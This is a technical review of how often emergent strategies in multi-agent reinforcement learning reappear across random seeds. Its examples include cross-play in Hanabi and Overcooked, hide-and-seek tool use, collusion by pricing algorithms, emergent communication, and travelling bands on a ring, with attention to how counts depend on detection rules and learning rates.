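Sorting runs by hand is slow, so researchers often automate it. Teiletche and colleagues use a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to check whether an episode matches a written description of a behaviour. They apply this check to agents that the same model programmed, but researchers could use a similar one to label training runs.

Any such classifier has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of runs with the strategy that it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of runs without the strategy that it wrongly flags. If the true frequency is $p$, then on average

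$$\text{observed share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Suppose the relay occurs in 10 of 100 runs, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It correctly flags 9 of the 10 relay runs and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. The observed share is 18%, nearly twice the true frequency, and half of the flagged runs are not relays. With the same error rates, the classifier would flag 10% of runs for a strategy that never occurs and 90% for one that always occurs.

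If both error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true share of runs with the strategy: $(0.18 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.10$. To measure the error rates, someone has to label a sample of runs by hand, including runs without the strategy. Classifying many episodes per run and taking the majority label also helps if the errors are independent, but not if the classifier labels a traffic jam in the doorway as a relay, since it will probably repeat that error in every episode of a run with frequent jams.

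### Cross-play

Cross-play compares runs without requiring anyone to name or recognise a strategy. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Train $n$ pairs of agents with different seeds.
2. Take the agent in the first role from run $i$ and the agent in the second role from run $j$, let them play many episodes together, and record their average return as $J_{ij}$.
3. Do this for every combination, which fills an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. The diagonal contains the self-play results, where both agents come from the same run.
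4. Subtract the average of the off-diagonal entries from the average of the diagonal.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the two averages as

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}.$$

The difference $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$ is the cross-play gap. In the second landmark experiment, agents from the four seeds mostly chose South, East, North and South respectively. If every agent always went to the landmark chosen most often in its own run, all four diagonal entries would be 2. Of the twelve off-diagonal entries, the two that pair seeds 1 and 4 would be 2 and the rest would be zero, so the cross-play average would be 0.33 and the gap 1.67. In the fifth experiment, where agents from all the seeds chose West, there would be no gap.

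Suppose a run learns convention $k$ with probability $p_k$ and mismatched agents earn nothing. Two runs then agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and the expected cross-play return is that fraction of the self-play return. With four equally likely conventions, the fraction is a quarter.

The method's name comes from work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with the same method and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

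That gap does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the twelve agents combined four network designs with three seeds each. Hu and colleagues also report results for an agent from an earlier study, paired with partners that differed from it only in seed. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with them. The researchers had picked this agent for its cross-play results, so a typical agent of that kind may have done worse.

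With more than two players, researchers also have to decide how to mix the runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents from three different runs had more difficulty than two copies of one agent playing with one copy of another. The four robots would raise the same problem, since a robot from a turn-taking run could join three relay robots or only one.

A large matrix of cross-play scores can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight seeds produce 28 pairs, but each seed appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues found three noticeably weaker seeds among the eight for one version of their program. Those three were only 38% of the runs but affected 18 of the 28 pairs, or 64%. The researchers therefore calculate uncertainty from pairings of different seeds in which each seed appears only once. They also found that cross-play scores tend to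 cluster around several values, a pattern that a few seeds may not reveal.

### What a cross-play gap means

A gap can mean that the runs have learned incompatible conventions, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes other possible causes. Some runs may have trained badly, or the agents may have learned the same strategy but fail when a small difference in a partner's timing or route puts them in a situation they have never seen.

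Gessler and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of a larger set of numbered bulbs. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed with each other's partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice used. When the researchers trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

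A later experiment tested for the same problem in Overcooked. Ten agents trained in ordinary self-play, and ten more started their episodes from a pool of situations collected by pairing agents from different runs. Every agent still learned only with copies of itself. The wider range of starting situations cut the gap from 61 points to 8 in the Forced Coordination kitchen and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Much of the original gap therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than conventions. However, the ten runs that shared the pool were no longer fully independent, which may have made their strategies more alike.

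Using more varied starting situations helped much less in new kitchens where only one chef could see the recipe. In one of them, the gap fell from 210 to 176, and in another it rose from 175 to 183. The agents had learned to communicate through arbitrary signals, such as placing an ingredient on a counter. Partners from other runs did not understand these signals, and varying the starting situations doesn't teach an agent what another run's signals mean.

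A small gap is also ambiguous, because the two runs may have learned different strategies that happen to work together, or the task may involve so little interaction that the partner hardly matters.

### Where runs agree and where they differ

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found almost no gap between the cross-play and self-play success rates of driving agents. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another city through self-play on a simulated map, with a penalty that kept it close to the imitation policy. They trained five seeds for each of three city pairs and tested every pairing of the five, including each seed with itself, at 48 saved stages of training. At every stage, the average success rate in cross-play was within about half a percentage point of self-play. At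 the most successful stage of the Boston-to-Singapore runs, both were 94.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the shared imitation policy and the penalty. The shared policy limits what the result shows about seeds, because the runs began with the same driving behavior instead of random weights. The traffic was also light, with a median of three vehicles per test scene, so there may have been few moments when two cars needed a convention.

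The seeds may also share a convention that people do not follow. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, the agents' success rate fell, and the researchers suggest that the agents had adapted to partners that merge and yield as they do. But replayed cars cannot react to the agents, which would make driving harder even if the conventions were the same.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked at individual situations in Hanabi instead of total scores. For every card an agent played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If plays fail less often than these probabilities predict, the players are probably getting extra information from a convention. One group of agents often played a card immediately after a hint about its colour. Based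 on the literal information, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents seem to have treated a colour hint as a signal that the card was safe to play.

Fukushima and Puphal compared two ways of sorting the plays. The first used five hand-defined situations. The second described each play by six features, such as the partner's last action and the hints the card had received, and treated each sufficiently common combination as a category. They formed the categories on half of the games and measured them on the other half. For the most advanced agents, the second method produced 105 categories, which explained 57% of the variation that the literal calculation left unexplained, compared with 21.5% for the five situations. Plays in one hand-defined situation, cards hinted earlier, beat the literal prediction by only 6.4 percentage points on average, but that situation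 included two categories of delayed plays that beat the prediction by 62.2 points.

The study covered five seeds for each of four kinds of agent that use conventions. For each kind, it examined the ten categories with the strongest signs of convention, 40 in total. In 18 of these, seeds varied more than chance would explain. This extra variation was small in common categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.9 points. All the large differences were in categories that made up at most 0.87% of plays. In one of these, the margin over the literal prediction ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 points across seeds.

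Such differences would barely change an average score. In the driving study, too, if two seeds clashed in only one scene in 200, the success rate would fall by at most half a percentage point. So although both studies suggest that runs can agree in common situations, the driving study doesn't show whether they agree in rare ones. Ten runs could produce the same relay among the robots on ordinary days and still differ in what the robot in the doorway does in a rare emergency, when the others need to leave.

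Categories can also fail to capture a convention when only its timing has changed. In another test, Fukushima and Puphal prevented the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The agents often played it a turn later instead, and the share of plays in the "hinted earlier" situation rose from 34% to 66%. If only immediate plays had been counted, the convention would have seemed to disappear.

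### Are mirror images one strategy or two?

In the landmark task, every trained pair learned to meet, but no landmark was the favourite in more than 7 of 20 runs. Whether the runs found the same strategy depends on whether meeting in the West counts as the same strategy as meeting in the East.

Hu and colleagues give a precise definition of such variants. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. For the movement from one state to the next, this means

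$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$

and the same must hold for rewards and observations. If a symmetry turns one group's policies into another's, the two groups earn the same return and differ only in their labels. A quarter turn of the plane turns a pair that always meets in the East into one that always meets in the North. It cannot turn either into a pair that divides its meetings between two landmarks, so even under this definition the 20 runs did not all learn the same thing.

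It makes sense to count mirror images as one strategy when asking what kind of behaviour a task produces, but they should count separately when asking whether agents from different runs can work together, because an agent waiting in the East will not meet one waiting in the North. Reporting the frequencies under both ways of counting avoids having to choose between them.

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced alongside cross-play, discourages agents from choosing arbitrarily between mirror-image strategies by randomly shuffling the labels for each agent's partner during training. In one example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but players from separate runs then match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points.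 Other-Play settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that players can identify regardless of the labels. In Hanabi, shuffling the card colours raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

However, some arbitrary conventions differ by more than a swap of colours. One Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours leaves this code unchanged, so it cannot produce the equally arbitrary code in which any colour hint means "play your fourth card". A researcher who merged only colour variants would still count these as two conventions.

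Some apparent mirror images are only approximate. People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, and Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy trained in Boston would work in Singapore if the map were flipped. Flipping the map improved the success rate only slightly, because the cities also differ in their roads and junctions. Similarly, a relay that passes boxes along the left wall mirrors one along the right wall only if the room and the box positions are symmetric. If more boxes start on the left, the two relays may earn different returns, and there is no reason to expect them to appear equally often.

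## How often have emergent strategies reappeared across seeds?

The most precise counts of how often strategies recur come from simulated markets, where researchers have repeated the same experiment a hundred or a thousand times. There is much less evidence about recurrence in hide-and-seek, the game that produced the best-known emergent strategies.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. The world contains randomly generated walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

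An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 if they go too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the agents went through six stages:

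1. Running and chasing. At first, hiders simply run away and seekers chase them.
2. Fort building. After about 25 million episodes, hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside.
3. Ramp use. After another 75 million episodes, seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in.
4. Ramp defence. About 10 million episodes later, hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building.
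5. Box surfing. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.
6. Surf defence. Hiders lock all the boxes before building. Baker and colleagues give no episode count for this stage.

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Surfing works because agents in this simulator can move themselves even when off the ground, so an agent that grabs the box beneath it takes the box with it. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of these strategies.

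The episode counts are approximate. They add up to about 110 million episodes before ramp defence begins, but elsewhere the paper gives 132.3 million for the default model. The two figures may come from different runs or from different criteria for when the stage begins.

Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and of the episode. When hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock more boxes during preparation. When seekers learn to use ramps, the ramps move more during the main phase. Box surfing is harder to detect because it increases box movement in the main phase only slightly, and the researchers note that distance moved does not show direction. When hiders learn to defend against surfing, they lock more boxes during preparation. Reward is also a poor guide to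 the stages, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

Baker and colleagues plot these statistics for three seeds, with a dotted line for each and a solid line for the average. They mark the six stages on the same plots but do not report how many of the three runs reached each stage.

One run is enough to show that surfing can emerge, but three are too few for a precise estimate of how often it does. Suppose all three runs reached it. A strategy that arises in half of all runs would appear in all three with a probability of 1 in 8, and one that arises in only 37% of runs would still do so 5% of the time. Three runs can also easily miss a rare strategy. One that arises in a fifth of runs has a 51% chance of being absent from all three, so hide-and-seek may well have other outcomes that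 nobody has seen.

There is evidence for the early stages beyond the three seeds. In a simpler arena with a fixed room, the agents again went from chasing to fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They did the same in a version where hiders also earned rewards for eating food. Agents could not lock ramps in the simpler arena, so the hiders instead pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes.

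Surfing and its defence also reappeared when each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, and in two of the less randomized environments. These runs make it unlikely that surfing was a fluke of one seed. They don't show how often it recurs across seeds, because each differed in something other than the seed.

Another variant shows that an unexpected strategy is not necessarily rare. The seekers earn a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collect, and the hiders lose the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues tried three versions of a penalty for hiders that came close to the walls, and the hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner under all three.

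### Do pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts?

Economists have asked whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude without any instruction to do so. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, builds on an influential experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and uses the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each firm sees both prices from the previous period and its own profit. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, it sells

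$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns $(p_i - c_i)\,q_i$. Here $a_i$ is the quality of its product, $c_i$ its cost per unit, $\mu$ a measure of how much the products differ, and $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing.

Both studies express profits on a scale from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. If $\bar\pi$ is a firm's average profit, the profit gain is

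$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}.$$

A high profit gain does not by itself show collusion, since both firms may charge high prices only because neither has learned that undercutting pays. Frick notes that PPO, the algorithm used for hide-and-seek, reached profit gains above 80% in this market by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Collusion in the stricter sense requires a threat that if one firm cuts its price, the other will respond in a way that costs the first firm more than it gained. Researchers test whether agents have learned this by forcing one of them to cut its price and watching what happens.

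Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning agents that chose among 15 prices. They ran their main experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was 85%. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for one period, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

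The frequencies are quite different when the same 1,000 runs are classified in other ways. The two firms settled on the same constant price in 277 runs, settled on different constant prices in 366, and moved through price cycles, mostly of two periods, in 357. In 505 runs, each firm's strategy was the best reply to the other's at the prices they charged. This is a stricter test than the forced price cut, since a run fails if either firm could profit at all by changing its strategy. The average loss from not playing the best reply was only about 0.2%.

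### What does 36% count?

Q-learning runs in this market take around a million periods, or more than a century of hourly price changes. Frick wanted to know whether a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, could learn to collude faster. For each firm, it trains one neural network, the actor, to choose a range of prices to draw from, and another, the critic, to estimate how profitable each price will be in the long run. It also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness, so that the actor continues to explore. An observation about one price changes the estimates for nearby prices, so learning needs far fewer periods.

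Frick trained pairs of these agents for 50,000 periods with 100 different seeds. The final profit gains ranged from about 10% to 60%, with an average of about 30%. The test for punishment had three steps:

1. Switch off learning and random choice, and let both agents play for 50 periods so that prices settle.
2. For one period, make one agent charge whatever price is most profitable against the rival's last price.
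3. Let both agents follow their learned policies again, and compare the first agent's profits over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut.

If $\pi_t^{\text{cut}}$ and $\pi_t^{\text{base}}$ are the agent's profits in period $t$ with and without the cut, its gain is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=0}^{99}\left(\frac{\pi_t^{\text{cut}}}{\pi_t^{\text{base}}} - 1\right).$$

An agent passes the test if its own gain is zero or negative, and 36% of the tests gave that result.

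Frick's introduction correctly describes the figure as 36% of agent-level deviations, while the abstract describes it as 36% of simulations. Frick tested both agents in each of the 100 runs and pooled the results, so 36% means about 72 of 200 tests. The published uncertainty range of 30% to 43% also fits 200 independent tests, though two tests from the same run are not independent.

The difference matters because the abstract concludes that high prices are mutual best responses, which requires both agents in a run to pass. Let $b$ be the number of runs in which both pass and $s$ the number in which only one does. Then $2b + s = 72$, and several very different results fit:

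| How the 72 passes fall | Both agents pass | Only one passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in pairs | 36 runs | 0 | 64 |
| Independently of each other | about 13 | about 46 | about 41 |
| Never in pairs | 0 | 72 | 28 |

So at most 36% of runs had mutual deterrence, and the share could be much lower. Both agents in a run face the same prices, so if one passes, the other is probably somewhat more likely to pass too, but the pooled figure does not show how often both do. The same caution applies to the 30% reported for Frick's experiment with three agents.

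The pass mark also affects the count. Most of the profitable price cuts in Frick's study gained almost nothing. The median gain over all 200 tests was 0.0029%, and three-quarters of the tests gained no more than 0.017%. If the rule had ignored gains below 0.02%, more than 75% of the tests would have passed. But a looser rule would also pass agents that barely punish, because a single period's extra profit is small when averaged over 100 periods.

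Passing the test does not prove collusion either. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the tests passed, more than at the end of training. A firm that already charges the competitive price has little to gain from cutting it, with or without punishment. By 50,000 periods prices had risen, and in all the cases that passed, Frick found punishment followed by a return to higher prices. About a fifth of the cases that failed also showed some punishment, but too little to deter the price cut. If the strategy is defined as punishing price cuts at all, rather than punishing them enough to deter them, its frequency is roughly 49% (36% plus a fifth of 64%).

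Differences between the experiments, rather than in how readily each algorithm learns to punish, may explain much of the contrast with the earlier figure of over 95%. Calvano and colleagues waited until behaviour had stopped changing, while Frick stopped after a fixed time. Calvano and colleagues' agents also had only 15 prices to choose from, charged higher prices and discounted future profits. But the earlier result is less sensitive to the pass mark, because a price cut typically cost the firm 3–4% of its discounted profits.

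### Taking turns to set prices

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, also used Q-learning, but had the firms take turns setting prices. When they could choose among only a few prices, they often settled on a collusive equilibrium and punished departures from it. With more prices to choose from, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Average prices in these cycles were above the competitive level, although the cycles were generally not equilibria.

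An average price can therefore combine the results of several strategies. Siegieda (2026) repeated Klein's experiment and sorted the runs into three groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar cases. In one group the firms settled on the monopoly price, in another they settled on a different fixed price, and in the third their prices cycled. When both firms remembered one period, only a minority of runs reached the monopoly price. Siegieda points out that an average price of 0.42 might not describe any individual run well, because it could come from a mixture of all three groups.

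All of these frequencies depend on the two firms' particular algorithms and market, so a strategy that appears in 95% of seeds can still disappear when the designer changes one assumption. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the Q-learning results, argues that the algorithm takes too long to learn collusive equilibria for them to matter to a firm. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, note that the collusive outcomes disappear under some reasonable changes, such as building into the algorithms the fact that demand falls when prices rise.

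### Protocols that work in some runs and fail in others

In research on emergent communication, agents have to invent a code. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, used a game in which a sender sees an object and describes it to a receiver in four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The receiver must then pick out the object among 100 candidates. The hardest version for ordinary training had 10,000 objects, each with four attributes that could take ten values. Ten symbols in four positions also allow exactly 10,000 messages, so a perfect code exists in principle.

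With REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, the receivers found the right object 51% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between runs. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah explain that the agents found a workable protocol with some seeds and a degenerate one, in which the messages carry too little information, with others. In the first phase of training their own system, the sender practises alone, playing both roles. Without this phase, accuracy was 28% with a standard deviation of 18 points. With it, accuracy rose to 86% and the standard deviation fell to 1 point.

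A mean accuracy of 51% with a standard deviation of 21 points is not enough to determine how many REINFORCE runs found a workable protocol. Those figures would result if one in five runs reached 93% and the rest about 40%, in which case good protocols were rare. They would also result if four in five runs reached about 62% and the rest only 9%, in which case most runs found a workable protocol.

On three sets of images, REINFORCE was stable, with accuracy between 86% and 93% and standard deviations of at most 2 points. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah suggest that images help because similar objects look alike. The inputs in the set of 10,000 objects lack this gradual similarity, so the agents have to learn an essentially arbitrary mapping.

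Even when every run succeeds, different runs may use different codes, just as they may use different conventions in Hanabi or Overcooked. If the ten symbols are interchangeable, any code has up to $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ versions that differ only in which symbol means what.

### Language models that learn together

Researchers have recently begun to train several language models together by reinforcement learning. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained teams built on four small models, with five seeds for each model, or 20 runs per game. All agents in a team used the same underlying model, but each had its own small set of trainable weights. At each decision, an agent picked an action such as "clean the nearest dirt" from a menu.

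One of their games was Cleanup, a social dilemma in which each agent gains by leaving a shared task to others. Seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow back only while the river is clean enough, but cleaning earns nothing directly. Before training, the teams collected no apples. After training, the four models' averages ranged from 60 to 106 apples per episode. Results varied a lot between seeds for three of the models. The model with the highest average had a standard deviation of 51 apples.

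In the run that Mao and Perrault examined for roles, three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and one hardly moved. Nobody had assigned these roles, so the split is a clear example of an emergent strategy, but the researchers checked who did what in only one seed. We can't tell from the other runs' rewards whether the split reappeared. A team that collects many apples must have cleaned the river, but its agents might have taken turns instead of specialising.

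A count of how often a strategy reappeared would also depend on whether it matters which agent takes which role. Seven agents can be divided into three eaters, three cleaners and one idler in $7!/(3!\,3!\,1!) = 140$ ways. If nothing in the game favours any agent, a particular division would appear in only 1 of 140 runs on average, even if every run produced a three-three-one split.

In an Overcooked kitchen layout where either cook could make soup alone, trained pairs earned high rewards, but one cook did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a layout where neither cook could make soup alone, the pairs learned to hand over ingredients. In Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples dies if the agents pick it bare, trained teams kept about 2.5 of the 6 patches alive to the end of the episode, while untrained models used up all six about halfway through. These figures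 are averages, and 2.5 patches could come from five similar runs or from a mix of runs that kept most patches alive and runs that kept few.

The seed also controls more in this study than in most others. In Mao and Perrault's experiments, it determines the menu of available actions as well as the initial weights and random choices. Some of the variation between their runs may therefore come from different menus instead of different learning histories.

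### Which strategies get reported?

Studies with few runs tend to exaggerate the frequency of rare strategies, because researchers can only describe strategies that appeared in their runs. Suppose a strategy arises in 10% of runs and each team trains three seeds. The probability that a team sees it at least once is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. Among the teams that see it, the average share of runs with the strategy is 0.10/0.27, or 37%. The average published frequency would be nearly four times the true one, even if every team counted correctly. With 100 seeds, the strategy would almost always appear, and the average share would be very close to 10%.

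Other choices make strategies appear to recur more often. Mao and Perrault picked their training settings from small pilot runs with stability in mind. This is a sensible way to use limited computing power, but it probably makes the final runs more alike than runs with untested settings would be. Frick's plots of punishment include only the cases that passed the test, and Frick warns that readers who take them as a description of all runs will overestimate how reliably the agents learn to collude.

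Publication does not always favour recurring strategies. Researchers publish seed-dependent results when these make another method look better. In the study of emergent communication, REINFORCE's unstable runs serve as the baseline for a more stable method. A striking behaviour may also be published after a single run because it is interesting that it happened at all. The strength of the overall bias is unknown because nobody can count the unpublished runs.

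The table brings these results together with three counts from earlier sections.

| Study | Strategy | Runs | Count or share | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six stages of hide-and-seek | 3 | Plotted for each run, not counted | Movement and locking of boxes and ramps |
| Calvano and colleagues | Punishment that deters a price cut | 1,000 | Over 95% of cases | A forced one-period cut lowers discounted profit |
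| Calvano and colleagues | Mutual best replies | 1,000 | 505 | Neither firm could do better at the prices reached |
| Calvano and colleagues | One shared, constant price | 1,000 | 277 | Final prices |
| Frick, two agents | Punishment that deters a price cut | 100 | About 72 of 200 tests; both agents in at most 36 runs | A forced one-period cut brings no gain over 100 periods |
| Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah | Workable code, with REINFORCE | Several | Mean accuracy 51%, standard deviation 21 points | Share of objects identified |
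| Mao and Perrault | Separate cleaners and eaters | 20, of which 1 checked | 1 of 1 | Apples eaten and places visited |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1,000 | Over 80% | Pair of strategies learned |
| Claus and Boutilier | Either of two equal conventions | 100 | About half each | Action on which both agents settled |
| Teiletche and colleagues | Meeting in the West, the most common landmark | 20 | 7 | Landmark where the pair met most often |

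## Does the frequency depend on training length and learning settings?

Most of the frequencies in the table come from one set of learning settings and one training length. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers have to repeat the whole experiment many times, which is practical only when each run takes little compute. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Yefei Zhang and Yuxuan Zhao used a model that took about 15 seconds per run on one processor core, and their largest experiment had 4,080 runs. The same strategy appeared in none of the runs at some settings and in all of them at others.

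### Bands that travel around a ring

The model is a ring of 64 patches with 640 agents, or ten per patch on average. Of these, 448 are cooperators, which produce a resource wherever they stand, and 192 are defectors, which produce nothing. Both types consume the resource on their patch, and some of it spreads to neighbouring patches. Agents never change type, so they learn only where to move.

If $\varphi$ is the concentration of the resource on a patch and $n$ is the number of agents there, each agent on the patch earns, per unit of time,

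$$\Pi_C = 7\varphi - 1 - \frac{n}{20} \quad \text{(cooperators)}, \qquad \Pi_D = 6\varphi - \frac{n}{20} \quad \text{(defectors)}.$$

Producing the resource lowers the payoff by 1, and crowding lowers it by $n/20$. Agents of both types therefore do best on rich, uncrowded patches. The payoff does not depend on whether an agent moves left or right.

Twice per unit of time, each agent stays where it is or moves one patch to the left or right. It observes the resource and the number of agents on its own patch, and how each neighbouring patch compares on both. That makes six observations with three levels each, or $3^6 = 729$ possible situations. Every agent has its own table of Q-values, or Q-table. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, earning $R$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates one entry:

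$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + 0.779 \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. At 0.05, the entry moves 5% of the way to its new target. The rate can differ between cooperators and defectors, but not within either group.

Training lasts 200 episodes, in which each agent makes about 80,000 decisions. The probability of a random action falls from 30% to 1% over the first 160 episodes. Zhang and Zhao then freeze the Q-tables, scatter the agents around the ring again and let them move for 400 units of time. Because the agents are no longer learning, any pattern must come from the policies they learned during training.

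In some runs, the cooperators gather into bands that move steadily around the ring, with the defectors slightly behind. To detect this, Zhang and Zhao compare the distribution of cooperators at one moment with that five time units later, and find the rotation of the ring that best aligns the two. They repeat this 196 times in the second half of the test. A run counts as coherent travel if the average correlation after alignment is above 0.7 and more than 90% of the comparisons show movement in the same direction. The correlation threshold excludes shapeless fluctuations, since agents that move at random average only 0.31, and the direction threshold excludes clusters that stay in place.

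### From 0 of 20 to 19 of 20

When both types learned at a rate of 0.05, the cooperators formed clusters, but these did not travel in any of 10 runs. When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, bands traveled in all 10 runs, both with rates of 0.2 and 0.05 and with rates of 0.05 and 0.0125 (the cooperators' rate comes first here and below). A researcher who had tried only one of these ratios might have concluded that the game never produces traveling bands, or that it always does.

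Zhang and Zhao then kept the defectors' rate at 0.05 and raised the cooperators' rate in steps of about 12%, with 20 seeds at each step.

| Cooperators' learning rate | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with traveling bands | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

A researcher who chose a rate of 0.1 would correctly report a frequency of 40% for that setting, while one who chose 0.112 would correctly report 80%. Pooling all five rates in the table gives 45 of 100, but that result depends mostly on which rates were included. Pooling the next four higher rates, from 0.141 to 0.2, gives 77 of 80.

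The frequency is less sensitive at lower rates. No band traveled in any of 420 runs at the 21 rates from 0.006 to 0.063, a tenfold range. The count of 0 of 20 at 0.03 therefore holds across a wide range of settings, whereas the count of 8 of 20 at 0.1 applies to almost no other rate. A single count can't show how sensitive the frequency is to the rate, but a few runs at slightly higher and lower rates can.

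The detection rule also matters more where the frequency changes steeply. Bands traveled in four of the first ten runs at 0.1, under a rule that required 90% of comparisons to agree on the direction. The count would have been six with a threshold of 80% and three with a threshold of 95%. In both conditions with a ratio of four, all ten runs would have passed at any of these thresholds.

How often bands traveled depended on the size of the two learning rates as well as their ratio. When cooperators learned twice as fast as defectors, bands traveled in 10 of 10 runs at rates of 0.05 and 0.025, in 4 of 10 at 0.1 and 0.05, and in 2 of 10 at 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the cooperators' rate can also make traveling bands less common. With the defectors' rate at 0.05, the count fell back to 13 of 20 runs when the cooperators' rate reached 0.8. In a map of 225 combinations of the two rates, bands traveled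 only where cooperators learned faster than defectors.

Properties of the environment can have a similar effect. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single goal on a square grid, with 50 seeds for each of 19 combinations of grid size and crowding. An episode succeeded if every agent reached the goal. Agents coordinated on small, sparsely populated grids, but the success rate fell towards zero as the grids became larger or more crowded. Coordination emerged quickly with 16 agents on a 16-by-16 grid, but repeatedly formed and collapsed with 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid.

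Yamaguchi reports averages over the seeds, so the results show where coordination becomes unreliable but not in how many runs it appeared.

### Longer training can add or remove a strategy

The counts on the ring so far are for policies trained for 200 episodes. To test shorter and longer training, Zhang and Zhao trained ten seeds for 800 episodes at each of 32 pairs of learning rates and tested frozen copies of the policies at five points along the way. The table shows five of the 32 pairs.

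| Rates (cooperators, defectors) | 50 episodes | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025, 0.0125 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.05, 0.0125 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.089, 0.05 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.141, 0.05 | 0 of 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

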